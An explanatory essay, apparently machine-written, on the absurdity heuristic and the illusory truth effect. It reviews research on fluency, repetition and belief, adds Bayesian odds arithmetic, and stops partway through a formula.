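# The absurdity heuristic: are strange ideas judged false because they are unfamiliar?

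## What is the absurdity heuristic?

The absurdity heuristic is the habit of treating a claim as improbable because it seems bizarre or untypical. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a slower calculation. People use this one all the time. Nobody works through the physics before disbelieving a neighbour who says that a broken egg put itself back together. Absurdity bias is the error that results when people apply the heuristic where it is unreliable, or cling to it against better evidence. *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, a short blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), gave both terms their usual meaning, though psychologists had already studied the components of the heuristic for decades. There is still dispute over what the feeling of absurdity consists of. It may summarise much of what a person knows about the world, or it may be mostly the difficulty of taking in an unfamiliar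 idea, which people then mistake for a sign that the idea is false.

As part of its Neom development, Saudi Arabia planned a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and, in the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison, as long as Ireland. Most people who hear of it decide at once that nobody will build it. Alexander did too, in a post that mostly mocked the plan. After a reader raised concerns, he asked himself in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022) whether he had any argument beyond "that's absurd", and whether he needed one.

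People who hear about such a building judge that it will not be built. The building is also unlike any they have seen, it is hard to picture, and it conflicts with what most adults know about money, concrete and government megaprojects. These reactions are easy to confuse with one another, and much of the disagreement over the absurdity heuristic is about where that judgment comes from.

### Absurdity as lack of resemblance

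Yudkowsky based his account on the first impression, that the thing looks like nothing familiar. He called the absurdity heuristic the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in *Judgment under uncertainty* (1974). People typically use resemblance to judge how probable it is that an object belongs to a class or that an event comes out of a process. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a neighbour describes a man called Steve as shy, tidy and fond of detail. People given a list of occupations rank them by probability in exactly the same order as by Steve's resemblance to the stereotype of each. When an object doesn't resemble a class, people judge it unlikely to belong.

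Yudkowsky's heuristic is the low end of this scale, where an outcome seems less probable the less it resembles what a process usually produces. His examples were an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, the dead coming back to life and machines thinking. Eggs still do not unscramble themselves, but people now argue about whether the software they use is thinking.

Yudkowsky also made two guesses, without data for either. He suggested that the brain may have separate machinery for detecting absurdity, which would make the heuristic more than the reverse of representativeness. He also suggested that people react more strongly to absurdity that would ruin a plan or that suggests a swindle. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street merely seems odd. People react more strongly if he says he will jump off a cliff because a little blue man will catch him, or if he asks for someone's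 wallet in return for the little blue man's gold. He suspected that forecasts of future technology provoke this stronger reaction.

Resemblance is only one possible explanation of how people decide what could happen. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* (2025), a study in developmental psychology, lists it with two others from earlier work: a child may try to imagine circumstances in which the event would occur, or look for a cause that could bring it about. If adults do the same, a claim could feel absurd because they can't think of a way it could happen, rather than because it looks odd.

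Resemblance is a flawed guide to probability because it ignores how common things are. This flaw is well documented, and the absurdity heuristic shares it if Yudkowsky is right about how the heuristic relates to judging by resemblance. There are many more farmers than librarians, which should weigh heavily in any guess about Steve's job, but it does not make him look more like a farmer. The flaw does no harm with falling objects, because the typical case is also the frequent one. It can do harm with kinds of event that have had little chance to happen yet.

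The heuristic is not a mistake in itself, because surface regularities often hold. Almost everything that people drop falls, although helium balloons are an exception. Yudkowsky called the heuristic a bias only when known laws or other abstract evidence should override the surface impression, or when the surface regularities do not last over the period in question. He thought it had an extremely poor record for judging claims about the future.

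### Two senses of "absurd"

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that people use the word "absurd" in two ways. It can mean that a claim sounds wrong before anyone has looked into it. Yudkowsky had remarked in the discussion under his preceding post, *Stranger Than History* (2007), that people tend to judge absurdity "by surface features, without in-depth study of a topic". "Absurd!" can also mean that a claim has a near-zero probability, below one in a hundred or one in a thousand, where a milder speaker would have said "unlikely".

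The commenter accepted that sounding implausible isn't enough to justify giving a distant prediction a near-zero probability. But the commenter took Yudkowsky to be making the stronger claim that surface implausibility is no evidence at all, so that lowering one's probability even slightly because of it would be an error. The commenter reasonably doubted this, since a cue can be weak evidence without justifying a thousandfold change in probability. A good part of the disagreement over the heuristic comes from confusing weak evidence with strong evidence, which takes people straight from a fair observation ("this sounds odd") to an extreme estimate.

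Another commenter calculated how much accuracy a forecaster can lose by treating absurd-sounding claims as almost certainly false. Suppose the forecaster gives each of ten such claims a 1% chance, and one turns out to be true, so 10% would have been accurate. The forecaster gave the true claim a tenth of the probability it should have had. On each of the nine false claims, the forecaster did slightly better than someone who said 10%, by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Those nine gains multiply to about 2.4, so the forecaster does worse overall, despite being right about nine of the ten claims, because the loss on the true claim is a factor of 10.

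Another suggestion in the same thread was that a claim is absurd when it contradicts an organising principle of a system of thought, so that accepting it would put the whole system in question. This explains why some claims provoke such heated argument, but it doesn't help us judge how probable they are.

### Fluency and disfluency

The difficulty of picturing the skyscraper relates to a different body of research, on processing fluency. Fluency is how easy it feels to read, understand, recall or imagine something, and disfluency is the opposite. Dark print on white paper is easier to read than pale print, a familiar accent is easier to follow than a strange one, and the same page can be harder to read at midnight than in the morning. Edge, introducing a conversation with the psychologist Adam Alter, described fluent information as taking little effort to process, often because something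 like it is already familiar, and disfluent information as taking more.

Fluency is a candidate explanation for disbelief because people notice how easy or hard something feels to process but are poor at tracing the source of that feeling. In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, Schwarz (2018) explains that a text may be hard to follow because the reader is tired, the light is bad, or the arguments are incoherent, and only the last of these is a fault in the text. In one experiment he describes, people who read exercise instructions in a hard-to-read font mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the exercise itself, and expected it to be more demanding.

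Different kinds of disfluency may not all work alike. Researchers distinguish perceptual fluency, the ease of making out the words, from conceptual fluency, the ease of grasping what they mean. Schwarz and colleagues (2021) treat the two as the same, arguing that different sources of difficulty feel much the same and have similar effects. Wänke and Undorf (2024), in *The Divided Tribes of Fluency*, challenge this with evidence that conceptual fluency affects judgments of truth more than perceptual fluency does. If they are right, an experiment with fonts may understate the effect of disfluency on judgments of a strange idea, because the words are perfectly legible and only their meaning is hard to grasp.

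Fluency does carry some information about truth, because material that agrees with what a person knows is easier to take in than material that contradicts it. But it can mislead in the same way as a visual cue that Tversky and Kahneman described at the start of their paper. People judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This rule has some validity, because the more distant objects in any one scene look more blurred, but in poor visibility it makes everything seem further away than it is. Similarly, a bad font or tiredness can make a statement seem less likely to be true by making it harder to process, whatever the statement says.

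### Two hypotheses about disbelief

This gives two explanations of why people disbelieve strange claims. On the disfluency account, people doubt strange ideas because such ideas are hard to process. Someone new to an idea has no picture or examples of it in mind, so they think about it slowly. The slowness feels like something being wrong, and they conclude that the claim is wrong. This would happen whether or not the claim is true. If the account is correct, making a claim easier to process, for example by repeating it or wording it more plainly, should make people believe it more readily, even though they have learned nothing that bears on whether it is true. People would also favor familiar ideas over unfamiliar rivals with equally good evidence.

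On the knowledge account, a claim seems strange because it conflicts with what the person already knows, and the feeling of strangeness sums up thousands of facts about the world that nobody could list on demand. Alexander's defence of laughing at Neom gives a reason to take this account seriously. Suppose he had calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget. The calculation would settle the matter only if the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could research Saudi construction costs, but he would then be assuming that the country has no secret construction technology, and his only argument for that assumption is that the alternative would be absurd. He concludes that any chain of reasons stops at a premise that people accept because its denial is too silly to discuss.

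The regress is a good argument that people cannot reason without such judgments, but it does not show that any particular one is accurate. Alexander agrees, since he thinks a man who hears about evolution, finds it absurd and refuses to consider it further is doing something wrong.

Both accounts can hold at once, even for the same person and the same claim. Schwarz notes that people stumble and slow down when information is inconsistent with other things they know, so disfluency may be how a person feels a genuine clash. Evidence that absurd claims are hard to process would therefore not, by itself, favour either account. The important question is how much of the disbelief is a disfluency penalty, which comes only from the claim being hard to process and not from any evidence against it, and how much comes from the clash with background knowledge. The proportions surely vary. An engineer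 and a novelist may find the same machine equally absurd, even though the engineer's reaction draws on much more relevant knowledge.

### Prior, odds and likelihood ratio

Saying how much strangeness should count requires a little arithmetic. The prior is the probability given to a claim before considering the evidence at hand. Odds express the same thing as a ratio, the probability that the claim is true against the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule joins them:

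odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an example from Tversky and Kahneman, an urn contains red and white balls, two thirds of one colour and one third of the other. Someone draws four red balls and one white. The chance of that draw is proportional to (2/3)⁴ × (1/3) if the urn is mostly red, and to (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) if it is mostly white. The ratio of the first to the second, called the likelihood ratio, is 8. With even prior odds, the odds that the urn is mostly red are now 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

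If the urn instead comes from a warehouse where only one urn in a hundred is mostly red, the prior odds are 1 to 99. The same draw still has a likelihood ratio of 8, so the odds afterwards are 8 to 99, a probability of about 7.5%. A strange claim is like the rare urn in that decent evidence can multiply its odds by eight and still leave it improbable.

People do not reliably take prior probabilities into account when they judge by intuition. Tversky and Kahneman told some people that a personality sketch came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The odds that the sketch described an engineer should have differed between the two conditions by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, but people gave essentially the same answers in both. They used the numbers correctly when they had no sketch, but answered 50% when they were given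 a sketch with no useful information. So we cannot assume that a gut reaction to a strange claim reflects a sensible prior.

The feeling of absurdity can go into the formula as evidence. If false claims strike a person as absurd three times as often as true ones do, the feeling has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, and the person should divide the odds that the claim is true by three. If true and false claims strike the person as absurd equally often, the ratio is 1 and the feeling should not change the odds. Difficulty reading a poor font also has a ratio of 1, as long as print quality is unrelated to truth.

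Odds also let us separate the disbelief caused by unfamiliarity from the rest. Suppose a listener gives a claim odds of 1 to 50 on first hearing it, and 1 to 25 once it is familiar, without having learned anything new about it. The disfluency penalty is then a factor of 2, and the remaining odds of 25 to 1 against the claim have some other source. This factor is harder to measure than to define, because no level of ease is neutral. If people find an easy version of a claim more believable than a hard one, the difference could be a penalty on the hard version or an undeserved bonus for the easy one.

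Alexander lists AI risk among his beliefs that many people have found self-evidently absurd. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may grossly underestimate a risk when its dangers are hard to imagine, and that vivid description can make an undertaking look far more dangerous than it is. Readers without the technical training to check arguments about AI risk have to decide how far to trust their feeling that these arguments are absurd, and whether the view of AI as a normal technology appeals to them partly because it is easier to imagine.

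## How does ease of processing become a judgment of truth?

Psychologists have mostly tested the disfluency account by making statements easier rather than harder to process, usually by repeating them, and checking whether people then believe them more. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and in a laboratory the second reading provides no new evidence for it. People still rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, which is called the illusory truth effect.

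### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated the effect in 1977, with trivia such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". Their participants gave higher truth ratings to statements they had seen in two earlier sessions than to statements they had never seen. Most later experiments follow a similar plan. In an exposure phase, participants read a list of statements whose truth few people know. After a delay of between a minute and several weeks, they rate a second list, which mixes statements from the first with new ones. The effect is the difference between the average truth ratings of the old and the new statements.

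In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) used claims about invented products so that nobody could know which were true. Each of their 527 participants read 60 claims about brands with names such as Yabu and Pulki. Labels marked some claims as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. After about 50 seconds of simple arithmetic, participants rated 120 claims from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"). Half were the claims they had just read. These had been selected at random for each person, so the only systematic difference between the old and new claims was that participants had read the old ones before.

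Participants gave higher ratings to claims they had seen before. They rated claims first labeled as advertising about as highly as the other repeated claims, and the researchers detected no change in the effect of repetition when they raised the share of advertising in the first list from 20% to 60%.

In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that truth ratings rose with the number of repetitions.

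### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of the effect's size, pooling 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. There was reason to expect exaggeration in this literature. An earlier review had found that 96% of the studies reported a statistically significant result, and in the pooled data small studies showed larger effects than big ones, which often means that small studies without significant results went unpublished. After correction for this bias, the estimate was g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

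The quantity g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. Suppose ratings on the six-point scale have a standard deviation of one point. An effect of 0.37 then raises a statement's rating from 3.5, the midpoint, to 3.87, just below 4, which means "more likely true". That is enough to sway some undecided people, but it would rarely turn firm disbelief into belief. The odds formula also cannot use g directly, because a rating of 4 is not a probability.

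Results vary a great deal between studies, and differences in method account for over a third of the variation. These are Ye and colleagues' estimates for the conditions that mattered most:

| Condition | g | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia and other standard statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Participants simply read or heard the statements at first exposure | 0.47 | 73 |
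| Participants did an unrelated task at first exposure | 0.42 | 213 |
| Participants judged truth at first exposure | 0.10 | 78 |
| No cue about truth at first exposure | 0.43 | 287 |
| A cue that the statement was true | 0.70 | 33 |
| A cue that the statement was false | −0.18 | 40 |

The rows are not adjusted for other differences between studies, so the numbers are only a rough guide. The negative value means that people who had some sign that a statement was false later rated it less true than statements they had never seen. Feedback and an unreliable source had this effect, while a plain label seemed to have none, although only five effect sizes concern labels.

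Repetition had about as large an effect on false statements as on true ones, and general warnings that some statements might be false did not reliably shrink the effect. A paraphrase worked at least as well as the original wording, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing exactly the same words again.

Most of the 366 effect sizes come from bland trivia that participants had no reason to resist. Repetition has not reliably raised belief in extremely implausible statements, so the average effect may not apply to absurd claims. Repetition may also raise belief in headlines less, because researchers did not select them to be neutral.

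### When people judge truth the first time

The row for truth judgments at first exposure stands out because the confidence interval around 0.10 includes zero. Bell and colleagues found the same thing in a second experiment. Earlier participants had only read the product claims, but these participants also judged whether each claim was true as they first read it. They later rated new claims just as true as old ones.

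One explanation is that the question prompts people to recall what they know about the subject, so they rely less on ease of processing. Some may remember their earlier verdict and repeat it. The protection seems short-lived, and Ye and colleagues cite work in which it wore off after about two days.

Phrasing a statement as a question may work in a similar way. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) had 100 people read sentences either as statements or as questions, and found an illusory truth effect only for the statements. In two larger experiments, questions also produced the effect, but a much smaller one than statements did. A question contains nearly the same words as the statement and is presumably no harder to reread, but it doesn't assert anything and may invite the reader to think about the answer.

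People tend to judge an absurd claim as soon as they hear it, which makes them more like the participants who judged accuracy than those who read passively. Familiarity may therefore increase belief in an absurd claim less than it increases belief in a fact about lithium, at least in the first days.

### Two explanations of the effect

According to fluency theory, the dominant explanation, reading a statement such as "lithium is the lightest metal" makes it easier to process the next time. The reader notices this ease but does not trace it to the earlier reading, and takes it as a sign that the statement is accurate.

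Ease of processing could also suggest that a statement is trivial or a slogan, so we need to explain why people take it as a sign of truth. *When Fluency Signals Truth* takes up a proposal by Schwarz that people hold naive theories about what their mental experiences mean. If someone believes that true statements are easy to process, they will treat ease as evidence that a statement is true. Someone with a different theory could draw a different conclusion from the same feeling.

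Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory holds that people judge a statement using the concepts in memory that it refers to. For "Lithium is the lightest metal", these include lithium, metals and lightness. Reading the statement activates these concepts and strengthens the connections between them. On the second reading, the concepts are better connected in a way that agrees with the statement, and this coherence makes it seem true. The repetitions have to agree in meaning, so a second sentence that mentions lithium and metals but relates them inconsistently should not seem truer.

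The theories are compatible and hard to tell apart using repetition alone, because a coherent network is also easier to process. Both can explain why paraphrases also produce the effect. Unkelbach and Rom found it even with nonsense such as "A ma is bigger than an omp", where readers have no prior knowledge and must form any connection from the sentence itself.

Delay does not settle the matter either. *The Trajectory of Truth* points out that under fluency theory the effect should shrink with time, since the extra ease is greatest soon after the first reading. But readers who notice that they have just seen a statement may correctly attribute its ease to that, which would weaken the effect at short delays. The pooled estimates are 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, Ye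 and colleagues found no steady decline.

According to fluency theory, people doubt a strange idea because understanding it feels effortful, so anything that reduces the effort should make the idea more believable. According to referential theory, they doubt it because their concepts are not connected in the way the claim requires, or are connected in ways that conflict with it, and the effort may only be a by-product.

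### Making the print easier to read

Varying colour contrast can test felt ease against referential theory. Strong colours on a white background are easier to read than pale ones, but they add nothing to what a reader has in memory about a topic such as lithium. If felt ease is enough, strong colours should make a statement seem truer, which referential theory gives no reason to expect. Varying contrast is also the most direct test of the idea that people take "hard to process" to mean "false", because the difficulty has nothing to do with the content.

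Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged the blue and red statements true more often than the others. The experiment became a standard citation for the claim that anything that makes a statement easier to process makes it more believable.

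The effect was small, though. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) put it at 0.13 standard deviations, about a third of the pooled effect of repetition. Other experiments on colour contrast gave 0.51 and, in one case, between 1.09 and 1.65. These estimates differ by a factor of about ten, so something other than contrast probably explains part of the difference.

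A more recent paper, *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025), reports two online studies, one of them preregistered. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster than the low-contrast ones, so the colours affected processing. However, they did not rate the high-contrast statements as truer. Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

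A defender of fluency theory could reply that reading speed differs from felt ease, and that the participants may have read faster without noticing. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since researchers often use speed as their objective measure of fluency.

Readers also appear to distinguish between kinds of ease. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) varied both repetition and visual contrast in one experiment. They repeated the content of statements but not the wording, so "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" came back as "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys". Some participants judged whether the statements were true, and others how attractive they looked. Repeating the content influenced judgments of truth more than contrast did, while contrast had more influence on judgments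 of attractiveness.

This agrees with Wänke and Undorf's view of conceptual and perceptual fluency. The weak results for colour are therefore evidence against the broad version of the disfluency account, in which any difficulty makes a claim less believable. They are much weaker evidence against a version limited to ideas whose meaning is hard to grasp.

### Learning that ease means falsehood

If people interpret ease of processing as a sign of truth, they should be able to learn a different interpretation. Unkelbach tested this in 2007, in experiments that Silva and colleagues describe in detail. Participants sorted statements that were easy to judge, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", into true and false, and received feedback after each answer. During this training, every true statement appeared in pale letters and every false one in strong colours, so the statements that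 were easier to read were the false ones.

Participants then judged, without feedback, statements that few people could be sure about, such as "Methuselah was the grandfather of Noah". They now judged the pale statements more likely to be true. In another experiment, Unkelbach gave people the colour training and then showed them old and new statements. They judged the new ones more likely to be true, although nobody had taught them anything about repetition.

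This result is the best evidence for fluency theory in the literature on the effect. Repetition should still have strengthened the connections in memory, and referential theory alone doesn't explain why a lesson about colours would make people treat stronger connections as a sign of falsehood. The result makes sense if people in both cases noticed that the statements were easy to process and applied the rule they had just learned.

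Training with colours does not fully transfer to repetition. Silva and colleagues trained 45 students, some with colours and others with repetition, and found that the usual tendency to take ease as a sign of truth was harder to reverse with repetition. In another experiment, they trained people with colours and then varied both colour and repetition. Participants took strong colours as a sign of falsehood but still judged repeated statements to be truer. The researchers suggest that the association between repetition and truth is harder to unlearn because people have spent a lifetime hearing true things more often than false ones. This leaves open whether repetition is a reliable guide to truth in any particular case.

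Unkelbach's large effects may also be compatible with Aktepe and Heck's null result. People can use the colour of the letters as a cue once they have been taught that it means something. Without that training, they may mostly, and rightly, ignore it.

### A bonus for old claims or a penalty for new ones?

The illusory truth effect is a difference in how true people judge repeated and new statements to be, so it does not by itself show that unfamiliarity makes a claim seem less true.

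Researchers can measure the effect of repetition by comparing old statements with new ones in the final test, or by comparing a statement's second rating with its first. If repetition only raised the ratings of old statements, the two measures should roughly agree. In an earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies, which Ye and colleagues summarise, the difference between old and new statements was 0.53, and the rise from first to second rating was 0.39. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, took a gap of this kind to show that ratings rise for old statements and also fall for new ones.

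The inference is weaker than it looks because people who give a first rating have already judged the statement's truth at first exposure, and that alone shrinks the effect of repetition. This could explain some of the gap between 0.39 and 0.53 without any drop in the truth ratings of new statements.

*Mix me a list* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2009) compared participants who rated a mixture of old and new statements, as in the standard experiment, with participants who rated only old ones. The effect was strong with the mixed list and vanished when every statement was old. Repetition had presumably made the old statements equally easy to process in both conditions, but that ease affected judgment only when participants also rated harder statements.

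Wänke and Hansen explain this with relative fluency, the idea that people respond less to how easy something is to process than to how much that ease differs from what they expected. Someone who lifts a heavy-looking barbell made of light plastic notices how light it is, while someone who expected plastic would not. Wänke and Hansen cite an experiment in which people read out real and made-up words and said which they had seen before. Made-up words such as "phrawg", which looks strange but sounds like "frog", seemed familiar more often than real words did, even though people processed the real words faster.

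The effect may instead have vanished because of how people use the rating scale. Someone who rates only old statements may spread their answers around the middle of the scale, as would someone who rates only new ones, so belief in the old statements could have risen without changing the ratings. Other studies don't settle the question. Only five effect sizes in the pooled data come from experiments in which different people rated the old and the new statements. Their average is 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is compatible with no effect or with a larger one than usual.

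The most direct evidence about a penalty comes from experiments with photographs. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, asked people to judge claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". Some claims came with a related photo that proved nothing, such as one of macadamia nuts. Others came with an unrelated photo, such as one of a rubbish bin, which the researchers expected to make it harder to think of anything relevant. The rest had no photo. They provide a baseline that repetition experiments lack, because the researchers had made these claims neither easier nor harder to process.

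When people saw some claims with related photos, some with unrelated photos and some with no photo, the related photos raised belief in the claims and the unrelated photos had no effect. When people saw only claims with unrelated photos and claims without photos, the unrelated photos lowered belief by about 0.19 standard deviations in each of two experiments. When each person saw only one of the three kinds of claim, neither kind of photo had a detectable effect, although about 300 people took part in each of those two experiments.

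So a claim that is hard to process can lose some credibility, but the loss was small and appeared only when people had easier claims to compare. The disfluency penalty therefore depends on the other claims being considered. The listener who moved from odds of 1 to 50 to odds of 1 to 25 as a claim became familiar might have shown no such change if every other claim under discussion had been equally new. An odd idea would probably lose less credibility in a seminar where every speaker proposes something odd than in a newspaper full of ordinary ideas, where the reader is in much the same position as a participant with a mixed list.

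## How much of the disbelief in a strange claim comes from its being unfamiliar?

Trivia statements are a weak guide to how people treat claims that sound absurd. Repeating statements that people reject outright is a more direct test. If the disfluency account is right, people should reject these statements less as they become familiar, and eventually not at all. If the knowledge account is right, repetition should make little difference.

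### Repeating blatant falsehoods

At first, repetition did not seem to make very implausible statements more believable. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found in 2018 that people believed fake news headlines more if they had seen them before, but that repetition had no effect on belief in statements like "The Earth is a perfect square."

A year later, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook offered another explanation of that null result. Repetition may make any statement seem slightly more plausible. That could move an undecided person from "false" to "true", but someone who is sure that the Earth is round would still answer "false" to a claim that it isn't, and the experiment would show no change. Fazio and her colleagues tested 80 statements that ranged from obviously false to obviously true. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers for moderately plausible statements and had no detectable effect at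 either extreme, as expected if it makes every statement more plausible by the same amount.

Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, looked for the hidden change with more repetitions and a finer scale. They used the 16 statements that people in the 2019 experiment had found least believable, including the claims that elephants run faster than cheetahs and that Benjamin Franklin lived 150 years. Each of the 232 participants rated how interesting eight of these statements were, five times each, and then rated the truth of all 16 on a scale from −50 ("definitely false") to +50 ("definitely true").

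New statements were rated −43.57 on average, where 0 is the midpoint of the scale, and statements repeated five times were rated −41.21. Repetition therefore closed only 2.36 points of the distance to the midpoint, or about 5%. The difference seems larger in standard deviations (d = 0.278) only because almost everyone's ratings were bunched near the bottom of the scale.

This result counts against the idea that people reject such statements mainly because they are unfamiliar. But everyone already understands elephants, cheetahs and running, so repetition may not have made the statements much easier to understand. Repetition might increase belief more for an idea that takes effort to grasp.

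### People who moved the other way

Of the participants, 53% rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, 19% rated them the same, and 28% rated them as less true. Lacassagne and colleagues suggest that some people may have taken the ease of processing a statement as a sign that it was false, since every statement in the experiment was highly implausible.

Chance could also produce such a group. Each person's score compared only eight repeated statements with eight new ones, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points. If repetition had raised everyone's ratings by the same 2.36 points and the remaining variation were normally distributed noise, about 38% of the scores would have been negative, more than the 28% that actually were.

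Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, give another reason to doubt that the 28% are a type of person whom repetition makes more sceptical. They cite earlier work suggesting that repetition either raises a person's belief or leaves it unchanged, but never truly lowers it. They also reanalysed 32 studies to separate real differences between people from noise. On a rating scale from −1 to 1, the standard deviation of the effect between people was typically 0.32 for trivia that few people know and 0.02 for trivia that most people know. Few of the studies used well-known facts, but the result suggests that people hardly differ in how much repetition sways them about such facts.

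### A formula for the effect of repetition

Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, wrote the idea of an equal increase for every statement as a formula:

P(judged true) = Φ((p + f − 0.5)/σ)

- P(judged true) is the probability that someone answers "true".
- p is the plausibility of the statement when it is new. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook let it run from −1 (highly implausible) to 2 (highly plausible).
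- f is the plausibility that repetition adds. It is zero for a new statement.
- 0.5 is the threshold. A person answers "true" if their impression of the statement at that moment is above it.
- σ is the standard deviation of those impressions, which vary around p. Aktepe and Heck set it at 0.5.
- Φ converts the result into a probability. It gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1.645) is 5%.

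Take a statement that 5% of people call true when it is new. The expression inside Φ must equal −1.645, so p is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.645, or −0.32. Aktepe and Heck estimated f at 0.068 from the 2019 data. Adding this to p brings the expression up to −1.51, and Φ(−1.51) is 6.6%. From an experiment by Nadarevic and colleagues they estimated f at 0.162, which gives 9.3%. The same calculation for other starting points gives these results:

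| Judged true when new | After repetition, f = 0.068 | After repetition, f = 0.162 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 24% | 30% |
| 50% | 55% | 63% |

These percentages are shares of "true" answers. A rise from 5% to 6.6% means that between one and two more people in a hundred answer "true", not that a typical person now thinks the statement has a 6.6% chance of being true.

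The table also shows why the early experiments could miss the effect. With the same f, 5 more people in 100 come to believe an ambiguous statement, but fewer than one in 200 come to believe a statement that only 1% believed to begin with.

It is less certain that f is the same for absurd and ordinary claims. Aktepe and Heck compared a version of the formula with constant f to three others, in which f increases with plausibility, decreases with it, or is largest at middling plausibility. The constant version did best on both sets of data, with a probability of at least 98% if all four were equally likely at the start. But when they gave all four versions the same prior for the size of the effect, its lead over the middling-plausibility version largely disappeared in the 2019 data.

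Researchers also cannot check from the data whether Φ is the right curve. With another common choice, the logistic curve, the same answers would imply that repetition has its largest effect on very implausible and very plausible statements. Whether repetition affects all claims equally therefore depends partly on the scale a researcher picks.

### The size of the penalty

We can convert these results into odds to estimate the disfluency penalty. A statement that 5% of people call true has odds of 1 to 19. Raising that to 6.6% multiplies the odds by 1.3, and raising it to 9.3% doubles them. Lacassagne and colleagues' ratings give a similar figure if we read their scale as a probability, with −50 as 0% and +50 as 100%. The average then rises from 6.4% to 8.8%, which multiplies the odds by 1.4.

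Both conversions are rough, because a share of people is not one person's probability and participants were not asked to use the scale this way. Still, the conversions suggest that a few repetitions lower the odds against a claim by a factor of about 1.3 to 2. Someone who put those odds at 1,000 to 1 would still put them at 500 to 1 or more.

The true penalty could be smaller, because repetition may have made the repeated statements seem more credible than they should. It could also be larger, because a rating scale cannot capture changes in belief when people already find a claim extremely unlikely. A person who moved from million-to-one odds against a claim to hundred-thousand-to-one odds would probably answer −50 both times, despite the tenfold change. The 19% of participants whose ratings did not change had an average of −49.7, so they had almost no room to rate the new statements lower.

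### Conspiracy claims

In 2023 Béna and colleagues found that repetition also raised belief in conspiracy claims, which people do argue about, unlike the claim that the Earth is a square. The effect was about four times larger for trivia, but the trivia had also been more plausible from the start, which could explain the gap.

Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, removed that difference by matching 36 conspiracy claims with 36 pieces of false trivia that people had found equally plausible. For example, they paired the claim that vaccines contain tiny devices for mind control experiments with "A hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land". Their 296 American participants read half of the statements once and then rated all of them from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true").

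Repetition raised the average rating of conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91, about 12% of the distance to the scale's midpoint, and that of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95, about 21% of the distance. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant in the main analysis, and Bowes and Fazio conclude that repetition affects the two kinds of statement similarly. They may be right, but the study had only a 41% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they observed, and a secondary analysis found a slightly larger effect for trivia.

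The effect of repetition did not depend on how strongly participants believed in conspiracies generally, or on how well they did on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Many participants had presumably heard some of the "new" claims before, such as that a conspiracy killed President Kennedy. If this familiarity had already raised belief in those claims, the experiment would understate the total effect.

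### Does knowledge block the effect?

Repetition can raise the average belief in a false statement by swaying people who know it is false, or by swaying only the few who are unsure. The difference matters for absurd claims because nearly everyone thinks they know that such claims are false. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) tested the two possibilities in three experiments with 618 German speakers.

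Some of the statements were falsehoods that most people can identify, on the level of "Lyon is the capital of France". Repetition made even these more believable. One group in the first experiment judged them true 15% of the time when they were new and 25% when they were repeated. The effect persisted in the later experiments, where participants earned money for correct answers.

Schmidt and Heck compared two models of how this happens. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory for the answer, and repetition influences them only if they find nothing. In the repetition-first model, people sometimes answer "true" simply because they have met the statement before, without consulting what they know. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the right answer, F the probability that they rely on repetition when they could, and G the probability that they guess "true" when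 they have nothing else to go on. The probability of calling a falsehood true is then:

- knowledge first: (1 − K) × (F + (1 − F) × G)
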